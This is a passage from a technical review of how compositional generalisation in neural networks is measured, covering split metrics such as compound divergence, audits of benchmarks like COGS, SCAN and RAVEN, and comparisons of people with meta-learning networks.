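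### When a larger distance is easier

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) dispute both this contrast and the usefulness of compound divergence. They point out that COGS has many different words but very few kinds of structure, which gives a network less information about structure to learn from. They measure "type diversity", the number of different ways to build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way to build a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" as another.

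To test this, they added plurals, adjectives and verb tenses to COGS and its successor SLOG, and generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN. Greater diversity was associated equally strongly with better generalisation to new words and to new structures. In the SCAN variants, accuracy also rose with compound divergence, the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues had found.

Compound divergence counts extra variety in training as distance, even when that variety helps the network. Suppose nine-tenths of the compounds in training never occur in the test, while the remaining tenth matches the test exactly. Training then contains every test compound, but the divergence is still 1 − 0.1^0.1, or about 0.21. Compound divergence is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty when researchers divide one fixed pool of examples in different ways, as with CFQ, but a poor one when they change what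 the pool contains.

A test combination can also look new but produce the same output as one seen in training. In PCFG SET, the string-editing task, `swap reverse` and `reverse swap` always produce the same string, so a network trained on one order may get the other right without recombining anything. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures this overlap by running pairs of operation sequences on 1,000 inputs and treating two sequences as equivalent if their outputs match in at least 1% of cases. In the strictest splits, no test sequence has an equivalent in training. The looser splits allow controlled amounts of overlap. A separate setting controls how much training and test differ in the distribution of single operations over the positions in a sequence.

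### Counting shared factors in images

Researchers can describe simple images by factors such as shape, size and colour. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (November 2025), a study from IBM and ETH Zurich, sets the difficulty of a split with the compositional similarity index, c, which is the number of factor values that the hardest test images share with their nearest training image.

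Take 64 images that combine four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), four sizes and four shades of grey. For c = 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Reserve some values of each factor. Here these are the star, size 4 and shade 4.
2. List every group of c + 1 factors. With c = 1, these are the pairs shape and size, shape and shade, and size and shade.
3. For the pair shape and size, remove from training every image in which both values are reserved. This takes out the size-4 star in all four shades.
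4. Do the same for the other two pairs. The size-4 star in shade 4 belongs to all three pairs, so the total is 10 images rather than 12.
5. Train on the remaining 54 images and test on the 10 that were removed.

Training still includes stars, size-4 shapes and shade-4 shapes, but never two of these values in one image. The size-4 star in shade 4 shares only one value with its nearest training image. The other nine test images each share two and are easier, so c describes only the hardest test image.

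Changing c gives what the study calls a ladder of difficulty:

| c | What training lacks | Training images | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every reserved value | 27 | extrapolation |
| 1 | any two reserved values together | 54 | recombination, strict |
| 2 | all three reserved values together | 63 | recombination, lenient |
| 3 | nothing | all combinations | in-distribution |

The difference between c = 1 and c = 2 matters because networks sometimes learn a pair of properties as one unit, as the networks in COGITAO did with pairs of steps. A network that had learned "size-4 star" as a unit could still pass at c = 2, because its training images include such stars in other shades, whereas at c = 1 they include none. Many earlier image splits, including Schott and colleagues', withheld only one corner of the space of combinations, so a test image could share all but one of its properties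 with a training image.

The method also requires fewer training runs, because one split tests all the factors together rather than one pair at a time.

### What image networks did on each rung

The researchers trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets, including runs that tested one pair of factors at a time. The datasets contain flat shapes (dSprites), single images from I-RAVEN puzzles, renderings of cars, rooms and solids, and photographs of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D). Each network had to predict the value of every factor. For each c, the researchers chose the reserved values to leave about 60% of the images for training.

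Almost every network scored at or near 100% on familiar combinations, except on the cars, where most networks trained from scratch scored 80–95%. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. A dash means the dataset has too few factors for that rung or the study reports no score.

| Dataset | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
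| Shapes3D (rooms) | 0.0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| dSprites | 0.0 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 97.9 | – | – |
| MPI3D | 0.0 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 96.0 |
| Cars3D | 0.0 | 33.9 | 51.0 | – | – | – |
| CLEVR (solids) | 0.0 | 24.7 | 45.5 | 71.7 | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.5 | – | – | – |

None of the network designs extrapolated at c = 0. This result is less informative than it looks, because the networks select each value from a fixed list of categories. The training data contains no examples of the reserved categories, so the networks never learn to output them. Schott and colleagues' networks predicted numbers instead, so they could have produced a value outside the training range.

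Above c = 0, accuracy mostly rises with c, but ResNet-18's accuracy on MPI3D drops by almost 30 points between c = 3 and c = 4. On I-RAVEN, the small image transformer Swin-Tiny drops from 28.0% at c = 1 to 1.9% at c = 2, although it scores nearly 100% on familiar combinations at both values of c.

One possible reason is that the algorithm has to reserve more values as c goes up, to keep the training share near 60%. On I-RAVEN it reserves 4 of 10 shades, 3 of 6 sizes and 2 of 5 shapes at c = 1, but 7 shades, 4 sizes and 4 shapes at c = 2. The test images share more with their nearest training images, but most shapes appear in a narrower range of conditions in the training set.

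Pretraining on a large set of photographs did not help. ResNet-101, a deeper network, scored 34.1% on I-RAVEN at c = 1 when trained from scratch and 7.7% when pretrained. Training the same design for up to 240 times as many steps, on pairs of factors from three datasets, did not produce a late improvement either.

In the pairwise runs, nearly every network design had difficulty with new pairings of shape and size in every dataset that has both factors. On dSprites, most ordinary networks scored exactly 0% on these new pairings, although they scored 100% on familiar ones.

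### Keeping the attributes apart inside the network

In an ordinary network, all the attributes share the same weights, so a correction for colour can alter how the network processes shape. The most direct remedy is a separate network for each attribute. This worked best overall, but it required 300–600% more weights.

The study proposes a smaller design, Attribute Invariant Networks. Each attribute has its own first and output layers, and all attributes share the layers in between. The image passes through the shared layers once for each attribute. When the network gets the colour wrong, training adjusts colour's first layer and the shared layers, but not shape's first layer. The design adds only 6–16% to the number of weights in ResNet-18.

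Accuracy at c = 1, in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

The new design beat ResNet-18 by an average of 23.4 points across all six datasets, but ResNet-18 is a fairly weak baseline. On MPI3D, DenseNet-161, a larger ordinary network, beat the new design with 57.9%. The new design's advantage is clearer on I-RAVEN, where the best ordinary network scored 44.9%.

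Giving each attribute its own part of the network doesn't guarantee that the part will ignore other attributes. The colour part still receives the whole image, and could learn to rely on shape if colour and shape are correlated in training. Even with a complete network for each attribute, accuracy on the cars was below 50%, compared with about 95% on combinations seen in training.

### Distances between programs

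Researchers can measure how new a computer program's code is separately from how new its behaviour is. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) does this with about seven million short formulas in one variable, such as `sin(x) + x`. A transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that reproduces them all.

The syntactic distance compares the structural pieces of two formulas. The semantic distance compares the shapes of their graphs, ignoring differences in scale. For example, `sin(x) + x` and `sin(x) × x` have nearly the same structure but different graphs, while `exp(log(x))` and `x` have different structures but the same graph for positive numbers.

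For each distance, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of the whole collection and drew a boundary around the nearest 80% of formulas. They trained transformers on formulas inside the boundary and tested them on new ones inside and outside it:

| Distance used | Solved inside (%) | Solved outside (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Syntactic | 18.8 | 13.0 |

The figures are for a single attempt, averaged over five runs. Unusual behaviour did not lower accuracy as long as the transformer could express it in familiar code, but unusual code lowered accuracy by about 30% in relative terms. Some of this loss may occur because formulas far from the centre are inherently harder. Training a network on the whole range and testing it on the same outer formulas would show how much.

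The choice of training data mattered more. A transformer trained on formulas with varied behaviour solved 30.5% of similar test problems but about 10% of the others. One trained on formulas varied in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% on all three test sets. This result fits Moisio and colleagues' argument for diversity.

When the training and test distributions differed, transformers solved problems that were closer, on average, to a training formula than the problems they failed. Voigt and colleagues see this as a sign that the transformers retrieve and blend stored examples instead of composing answers from basic parts. This is only a correlation, though, and a network that does compose could also do better near its training data. Larger networks did better, but each further gain of the same size took several times more computation, and the gap for unfamiliar structure did not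 close. The largest network had eight layers and wrote its answer without intermediate reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about today's large models.

### A distance that bounds the gap

Distances can also enter a mathematical guarantee. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) considers robots that follow a list of instructions and proves an upper limit on the difference between training and test error. If M is the largest possible error, then in simplified form

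`gap ≤ M × (change in single instructions + change in combinations + change in the data for the same instructions)`

The first two terms correspond roughly to atom and compound divergence. The limit is useful when the changes are small. If none of the test combinations occur in training, the second term is so large that the formula allows any gap. Strict benchmarks create exactly these cases, so the distance alone can't predict success or failure on them. The result depends on how the network uses the structure of the instructions.

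### Someone has to know the parts

Researchers need a record of the rules behind every example to compute compound divergence. To set c, they need the value of every factor they want to test. CFQ has the record of rules because a program wrote its questions. Keysers and colleagues considered an existing set of questions that people had reworded, but found it unsuitable because its structure would be hard to label consistently.

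The factor labels don't always have to be complete or correct. The IBM and ETH researchers repeated part of their experiment on the MPI3D photographs after removing the labels for two factors and adding errors to the labels of 10% of the training images. ResNet-50 still improved from 38.1% at c = 1 to 57.8% at c = 2 and 75.2% at c = 3.

For most real data, though, nobody has even a partial list that covers what matters. Ordinary photographs have no agreed set of factors, and no short grammar generates the text on the internet. Voigt and colleagues note that programs in general-purpose languages are difficult too. Some never stop running, and many change other data as they run, so comparing their outputs on a fixed set of inputs is no longer enough.

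## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A split controls which combinations appear in training, but not how the network reaches its answers. A network can pass by using a shortcut, a statistical cue that gives the right answer without the intended reasoning. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to recombination, such as an awkward output format or a badly chosen training setting. Several groups have therefore audited the benchmarks.

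### Answering without seeing the puzzle

The simplest audit is to hide the part of the input that the solver is supposed to need. Barrett and colleagues trained a network without the grid, and it scored about ten points above chance on PGM's neutral regime. Among one-rule puzzles, it solved 30.1% of those with OR but only 15.7% of those with a progression, so the cue it found was stronger in some puzzles than in others. Its accuracy was about the same for any number of rules. On three-rule puzzles, it got half as many right as WReN, which saw the grid.

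The original RAVEN set had a much stronger cue. Eren and colleagues report that Hu and colleagues found that a network given only the candidate answers came close to the best models of the time. This was because RAVEN's program made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer.

Suppose there are eight candidates and the right answer is a large dark triangle. Two wrong candidates differ from it only in size, two only in shade and three only in shape. Six of the eight candidates are then large, six are dark and five are triangles. A solver can find the right answer by picking the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the grid.

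Hu and colleagues repaired this in I-RAVEN by building the candidates in three rounds:

1. Start with the right answer and add a copy with one attribute changed, such as a small dark triangle.
2. Copy both candidates and change a second attribute in the copies, for example from dark to light.
3. Copy all four and change a third attribute, for example from triangle to square.

The eight resulting candidates cover every combination of large or small, dark or light, and triangle or square. Each value occurs in four of the eight, so counting values no longer helps to identify the answer.

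With the repaired candidates, familiar rules alone can also raise a score. A solver who works out that the answer is a large triangle, but doesn't know its shade, has two candidates left and will guess right half the time.

High scores on the original RAVEN are weak evidence of reasoning, but neural networks can also solve most of the puzzles in I-RAVEN, the repaired version. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list published scores of 98.5% for CPCNet, a network from 2023, and 97.6% for DRNet.

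On PGM, the network without the grid scored between 11.6% and 15.0% in the extrapolation regime and the five held-out regimes, which is close to chance. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the shortcut cannot explain successes such as WReN's on held-out triple pairs. But it might still explain part of a failure. If the cue works on validation puzzles but not on test puzzles, a network that relies on it will show a larger generalisation gap, even if its ability to recombine is unchanged.

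### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this with 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS were generated by programs, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery, which covers US geography, and Spider, which covers many databases.

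They compared six kinds of model. Four were trained from scratch: two recurrent networks, a transformer, and Neural-BTG, which has a built-in parser. The other two, T5 and BART, were pretrained. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the splits. The template splits of GeoQuery and Spider test query forms absent from the training data.

| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | GeoQuery, template | Spider, template |
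|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one direction | 0.4 | 61.1 | 21.3 | 46.5 | 1.0 |
| Recurrent, two directions | 0.0 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 55.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 64.8 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 4.6 |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 53.5 | 1.9 |
| BART | 0.4 | 63.1 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 21.6 |
| T5 | 95.0 | 70.3 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 39.6 |

BART and T5 are close together on COGS, but on the "jump" split T5 nearly solves the task and BART almost always fails.

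Sun and colleagues measured agreement with "concurrence", using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is

`τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs`

Six models make 15 pairs. If two splits rank 12 pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, Kendall's τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

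The average concurrence between two splits was 0.22, so two splits put a given pair of models in the same order only about 61% of the time. Chance alone can't explain this, because a split's concurrence with itself across different seeds averaged 0.76. Sun and colleagues counted 0.7 or above as high agreement, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached that level. Several of those ten pairs included an ordinary random split. For example, the concurrence between GeoQuery's random split and Spider's template split was 0.84.

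Sun and colleagues found that splits agreed slightly more when they shared a dataset than when they tested the same thing. Different splits of one dataset had an average concurrence of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the same kind of split on different datasets. Among splits that test longer examples, the average was 0.16, and SCAN's ranking was unrelated to the other three. Benchmarks ought to disagree if compositional generalisation is several abilities, as Hupkes and colleagues' five tests suggest, but splits that test the same ability should then agree more than splits that only share a dataset.

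Human-written datasets agreed better with each other (0.54) than program-generated ones did (0.22). But there were only two human-written datasets, both about database queries, so the higher agreement could reflect the shared task as much as who wrote the questions.

The choice of models also limits the study. Neural-BTG scored 12.3% on SCAN's random split, so it never learned the task, and its failures on the harder SCAN splits can't be used to judge how well it recombines rules. Many other SCAN scores are so close to zero that their order means little. Sun and colleagues did check whether very low or very high scores drove the result, and found almost no correlation between accuracy and concurrence (0.026).

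### Words a pretrained model has already met

In COGS, the test of a withheld combination relies on a word appearing only in certain contexts in training, but the data used to pretrain a model probably contains "hedgehog" as an object many times. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky raised this problem in 2022, and Sun and colleagues extended their experiment from COGS to GeoQuery and SCAN.

One audit replaced words with invented strings of similar length. One version used random letters, and the other alternated consonants and vowels to make the strings more word-like. The accuracy of the pretrained models, T5 and BART, dropped sharply, while models trained from scratch did about as well as before. This fits the idea that part of the pretrained models' lead came from exposure to the original words during pretraining.

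Some of the drop in performance could come from the invented strings themselves. Pretrained models split text into tokens, and an invented string may become an unusual sequence of them, so the model has to handle unfamiliar input as well as a new combination. Replacing words that the benchmark does not withhold would show how much the unfamiliar input alone lowers performance.

Replacing the words also changed the models' rankings. Concurrence between the original and altered versions was 0.54–0.69 for GeoQuery and about 0.6 for COGS, but below 0.3 for SCAN. With SCAN left out, agreement among the splits rose only from 0.63 to 0.66 after the replacement, so controlling for earlier exposure removes little of the disagreement between benchmarks.

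### How notation changes the score

COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out what a sentence means, but it marks an answer correct only if it matches one exact string of symbols. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed the notation while keeping the meaning, and found that three incidental features of the original had lowered scores.

The first is padding in COGS, which writes each variable as three symbols, such as `x`, `_` and `4`, though only the number matters. Removing the first two raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on proper names that appear only in isolation in training and as objects in the test. Wu and colleagues suspect that the padding skewed what the network learned about which symbols follow a comma. In the training answers, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times and "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times.

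The second feature, which affects deeper nesting, is that variables are numbered by word position, so longer sentences need higher numbers. If the highest number in training is 47, the network has not learned how to use 48. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples together and renumbered their variables, which gave the network long answers and high numbers but no deeper nesting. Networks that had scored below 10% on deeper nesting then far surpassed the best published results. Length and unfamiliar symbols had therefore caused most of the failure.

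The third concerns phrases like "the cake on the table". In training they modify only objects, which come late in a sentence, so the network never links them with low-numbered variables. None of nine earlier systems in Wu and colleagues' comparison had solved a single test sentence with such a phrase in the subject. Wu and colleagues tried three changes to the training data:

| Change to training | Recurrent network (%) | Transformer (%) |
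|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Move some objects to the front of the sentence | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Also insert filler words ("um") | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Add phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| The same, written in the notation of "on the table" | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Wu and colleagues credit these gains mainly to breaking the link between phrases and variable numbers. Moisio and colleagues disagree about the last two rows. They repeated the fourth row, where the transformer scored 32.0%, and then removed the new phrases from objects but kept them in subjects. Accuracy fell to 0.2%, even though the subjects still contained the low variable numbers. This fits their argument for type diversity, because without the new phrases in objects, the network never sees them in the same position as phrases like "the cake on the table". In the last row, the shared notation makes "painting"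 look like another preposition, so training in effect shows the withheld structure.

Notation accounts for about 20 points of the transformer's failure on this case. Much of the rest looks like a real failure to use a known structure in a new place.

#### A revised benchmark

ReCOGS, a revision of COGS, drops the padding, adds the joined examples and numbers the variables at random. It accepts any answer that matches the correct one after the variables are consistently renamed, with its parts in any order. Networks now solve some examples of every kind, but on modified subjects the recurrent network averages only 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Both do better if the variables keep their original numbering by word position, so that numbering had also made parts of COGS easier.

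Replying to a reviewer who worried that researchers would keep rewriting the notation just to raise scores, Wu and colleagues say that such rewriting is harmless, and even informative, as long as the meaning stays the same. As an example of a rewrite that changed the meaning, they cite an earlier version of COGS without variables, which represents "A zebra needs to walk" as if a zebra needs some zebra, possibly a different one, to walk. Networks scored much higher on this version partly because they no longer had to track which mentions refer to the same individual.

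Further evidence suggests that notation is only part of the problem. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) describes how Yao and Koller turned COGS into questions with answers in ordinary language. This helped pretrained models moderately when they could copy the answer from the text, but did little when they had to generate it.

#### Is the withheld combination a fair question?

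If modifiers appear only on objects, a learner could reasonably conclude that subjects can't have them. Wu and colleagues point out that many languages do treat subjects and objects differently. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019), Atticus Geiger and colleagues had proposed calling a split fair if a simple baseline can learn the task perfectly. The baseline stores what each operation does to each kind of input seen in training, then applies the operations step by step. Moisio and colleagues note that all three structural cases in COGS are unfair by this standard.

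Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict, because people can understand a long subject even if they have never seen its exact structure. They accept that Geiger's condition is sufficient for a fair test but deny that it is necessary. Their argument supports testing models on such subjects, but it does not show that the COGS training set contains enough information to get them right, because people draw on years of experience with varied noun phrases.

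### Training settings that hide an ability

In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber asked whether some transformers had failed because of how researchers trained them. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training when results on the validation set stop improving. Nearly every network soon scores close to 100% on that set, so the validation score can't show that the network is still getting better at new combinations.

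Turning off early stopping in the original code alone raised the transformer's COGS score from 35% to 65%, and a few other changes raised it to 81%. One of these changed how strongly the network weighs a word's position against the word itself. In the original setup, even changing the random seed from 1 to 2 dropped accuracy to 2.5%.

Kim and Linzen's 35% was therefore far below what a transformer could achieve with known words in new roles. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the better-trained network scored 95% on these lexical cases but still scored 0% on all three structural ones.

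Training longer also raised accuracy on the systematicity test of PCFG SET, the string-editing task, from 72% to 87%. Accuracy reached 96% when the model also applied the same layers repeatedly and encoded position as the distance between words instead of a place in the sequence.

The change in position encoding had its clearest effect on SCAN's longer commands. When training included answers of up to 26 actions, a transformer with repeated layers scored 21% on longer answers using ordinary positions and 100% using distances between words. With SCAN's original limit of 22 actions, the scores were 2% and 20%. The remaining problem is handling new combinations of commands. The 22-action limit leaves some combinations out of training entirely, and these make up 80% of the test. A network that handled the extra length perfectly but none of the missing combinations would score 20%.

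Csordás and colleagues' best transformers averaged 20% accuracy on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, barely above the 19% in earlier work, so poor training settings don't explain every low score.

Researchers who choose settings on ordinary validation items may therefore discard networks that generalise well, but if they choose them on the test set, the combinations are no longer withheld from development. Keysers and colleagues recommend tuning only on ordinary data. Csordás and colleagues propose a separate validation set of withheld combinations, with a different and preferably harder set for the final test. They also recommend selecting networks by accuracy rather than loss, the usual measure of error during training. On CFQ and COGS, loss on test items rose even while accuracy improved, because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

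### What the tasks leave out

The audits above ask whether benchmarks measure recombination accurately. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, published in September 2026, argue that many benchmarks test too narrow a version of it. They identify three simplifications:

- The parts barely affect each other. In SCAN, "jump twice and walk" is just the actions for "jump twice" followed by the action for "walk".
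- Many tests rely on productivity, so the main novelty is greater length.
- The input already lists the steps. The network has to carry out a plan but never has to find one.

In their own task, TranSGrid, a network receives two 6×6 boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move shifts a row or column, swaps it with a neighbour, or rotates a 2×2 block. Any series that works counts as correct.

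Moves interact because they affect overlapping cells. For example, a board might start with the row `1 2 3` above `4 5 6`. Rotating the left block clockwise, then the right block clockwise, then the left block back produces `2 6 1` above `4 5 3`. The 4 and the 5 have moved and returned, so it is hard to infer the moves from the final board. Qi and colleagues wrote 12 short programs of this kind, with three to five moves each, and built them into many of the TranSGrid problems.

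They trained seven transformers on 30 million examples that needed one to nine moves. An ordinary test set contained new problems made in the same way, with up to 12 moves. They also made two easier versions of TranSGrid. In one, moves act on separate parts of the board for problems of up to nine moves. In the other, the network receives every move except the last. The table shows accuracy in per cent with one attempt per problem:

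| Network size (weights) | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Separate moves | Only last move missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.8 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 32.7 |
| 11 million | 71.3 | 32.1 | 74.9 | 53.0 |
| 88 million | 79.6 | 55.3 | 78.4 | 65.3 |

Interacting moves make problems much harder even without extra length. The problems are spread evenly over the 12 lengths, so bounds on the largest network's accuracy can be calculated for problems of one to nine moves. It solved between 67% and 74% of these problems in TranSGrid, but at least 97% when the moves were separate. This supports Qi and colleagues' claim that longer examples are not the only way to make recombination hard.

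The evidence on listed steps is weaker. Qi and colleagues state that both easier versions bring accuracy back to roughly the level of the ordinary test. But with one attempt, the five larger networks stay well below that level when only the last move is missing. The largest comes close only with eight attempts (78.4% against 80.2%). A network that could follow the given moves correctly should find one last move easy, so part of the difficulty is probably keeping track of the board.

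Designers of the older tasks have a reasonable defence. SCAN lists the steps so that a failure cannot come from a poor search for a plan, whereas a low TranSGrid score could come from errors in searching, tracking or recombining. TranSGrid also makes interacting moves more common but does not withhold a stated set of combinations from training. Training a network on many more examples of the 12 programs would help show whether it struggles with them because they are unfamiliar or because they are difficult. The criticism applies mainly to tasks like SCAN and COGS, since a matrix puzzle already requires the solver to discover the rules.

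### Checks for a sound suite

Each of these problems suggests a check that designers can run before they publish a benchmark:

1. Train a network with an essential part of the input hidden, and test it on both validation and test items. It should score at chance on both.
2. Confirm that every test item needs a withheld combination. Many puzzles in A-I-RAVEN's A/Position regime do not.
3. Score a network trained on all combinations on the same test items, to separate novelty from other difficulty.
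4. Rewrite the answers in a second notation with the same meaning, and accept every equivalent answer. Large changes in score point to the notation.
5. Include test items that are new in structure but no longer than the training items and use no unseen symbols.
6. Provide separate validation and test sets of withheld combinations, and report several seeds with a fixed length of training.
7. For pretrained models, replace withheld words with invented ones, and replace some ordinary words too, to measure the cost of strange input.
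8. Compare the ranking of models with the ranking on another benchmark that claims to test the same ability, after removing models that fail the ordinary test.

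## Comparisons with people, and networks trained to learn new rules

Moisio and colleagues defended the hardest COGS sentences by arguing that people can understand them. Arguments like this make human ability the standard, so it matters how well people do on such tests. But a fair comparison is hard to set up, because people and networks come to the tests with different experience. A person trying a matrix puzzle for the first time has had no training on the task but has years of experience with shapes, numbers and language, whereas a network has none of that experience but may train on 1.2 million puzzles of the same kind.

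For this reason Barrett and colleagues gave no human baseline for PGM, which they thought would be misleading. They instead printed 18 sample puzzles, with four clearly different sizes and shades in place of the usual ten. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while those with no experience often failed to answer all the questions. These trials were too loosely run to compare with WReN's 62.6%, but they suggest that practice matters for people too. Barrett and colleagues also expect people's ability to recombine rules to have limits. Someone who has mastered XOR on colours might still be unsure what XOR on sizes would mean.

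### An invented language with seven words

Giving people and networks a language that is new to both reduces the difference in their experience. Lake and Baroni (2023) did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using instructions whose answers are rows of coloured circles. Earlier arguments about human systematicity had relied mainly on thought experiments.

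The language has four words for colours and three for functions. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

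In the last row, "kiki" applies after "blicket", so it swaps "green red green" with "blue".

Participants saw 14 study instructions with their answers: the four colour words, two examples of each function and four longer combinations. They had to reproduce these answers, with feedback, before they moved on to ten new instructions without feedback. The study items stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory. Like "jump" in SCAN, the colour word "zup" appeared alone in the study items and in combinations at test.

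The 25 participants gave exactly the right answer in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the study items. Random guessing would get 2.8% of two-circle answers right, and far fewer of the longer ones. Lake and Baroni calculated the participants' scores after excluding five other people who failed attention checks, and 13% of the remaining data, where a participant had not reproduced the study items within three attempts.

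The mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, the participant gave one circle per word, as if "fep" were another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki", the participant kept the colours in the order of the words, for example answering "red blue" to "dax kiki lug".

Lake and Baroni then asked 29 other people to guess the answers to seven instructions without any examples. Their answers showed the same two preferences, and a third for giving different instructions different answers. Seventeen people's answers fitted all three perfectly. People therefore bring expectations about language to the task, which sometimes help them find the rule and sometimes mislead them.

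### A new language in every episode

An ordinary transformer trained on the 14 study instructions got none of the ten new ones right in any of ten runs. Lake and Baroni's alternative, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network to work out a new language from examples. Training consists of 100,000 short tasks called episodes:

1. A program draws a new set of rules, with four colour words and three functions. In one episode "lug" may mean blue, and in the next it may be a function that repeats and rearranges its neighbours.
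2. The program uses these rules to generate study examples with answers, and queries whose answers it hides from the network.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as one long input, and writes an answer.
4. Training adjusts the weights towards the target answer, then moves on to an episode with different rules.

Since the words change their meanings from one episode to the next, the network has to find what "lug" means in the study examples and can't rely on a meaning stored in its weights. It must also answer the study examples themselves as queries, which trains it to look up what it has been shown. Lake and Baroni kept the exact set of rules for the language in the human experiment out of training. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network has to work out that language from the study examples in its input.

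The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. The best of ten runs answered every test query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni also drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, to compare the spread of its responses with people's:

| Measure | People (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any studied | 72.5 | 77.8 |
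| Errors with one circle per word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| "Kiki" errors that keep the word order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The close match in overall accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained this version of the network to make mistakes. In 20% of training queries, a share chosen to approximate the human error rate, they replaced the right answer with the result of a human-like strategy. A coin flip decided whether that strategy was to translate each word into one circle or to apply the rules in a way that might mix up a function's arguments. The network's errors reflect this training procedure more than they reflect human behaviour, since people gave one circle per word much less often. Roughly the same instructions were difficult for the network and for people, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries.

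### SCAN and COGS under the same method

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni used no human data. They made episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the existing training examples, so that "walk" might mean `JUMP` in one episode and `LOOK` in another. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
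| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, known words in new roles | 93.92 | 99.13 |
| SCAN, longer answers | – | 0 |
| COGS, new structures | – | 0 |

The shuffling gives the network some of the same help as the earlier repairs to SCAN. On SCAN, the program shuffles "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" together with "left" and "right", while words such as "twice" keep their meanings. On COGS, it shuffles common nouns only with common nouns and names only with names. Each word in a group therefore appears where the others do, including in places where it never appeared in the original training data. On COGS, the program also sometimes replaces a common noun with a name, which puts names in new places too.

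Shuffling words doesn't create new sentence structures or longer answers, and the network failed completely on tests of both. Yet the same method had produced 77.8% accuracy on longer answers in the invented language. There, many training episodes had queries longer than their study examples, so the network had practised going beyond the examples. The SCAN episodes gave it no practice with answers as long as those in the test, which explains the different result.

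### Does the training cover the test?

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the network was trained on the same task and class of languages it was tested on. The exact set of rules was new, but training had covered each kind of rule in it. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 validation episodes for the same problem. They found that 179 use a combination of functions that also occurs in the training episodes, if one ignores which word names which colour or function. A network could do well on these by recognising a stored combination and using the study examples to match words to colours and functions.

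A network that had learned to recombine should also handle nearby cases. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this on the version trained only on correct answers, which had generalised best. They generated 100 random instructions in the language from the human experiment and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 instructions correctly under every assignment, 25 under none, and 24 under only some, although the assignment makes no difference to the rules.

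One instruction has the form "A blicket B kiki B fep", where B is the colour word that appears only by itself in the study examples. The network was right in 46% of cases, although it had mastered the same instruction with B in place of A. Accuracy was 62% when B was green and 16% when it was yellow. Some of the wrong answers fit another way of grouping the words, and counting those as correct raises overall accuracy to 70%. Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised accuracy to 64%, or 86% with the other grouping allowed, so order explains part of the failure, although it shouldn't affect a systematic learner.

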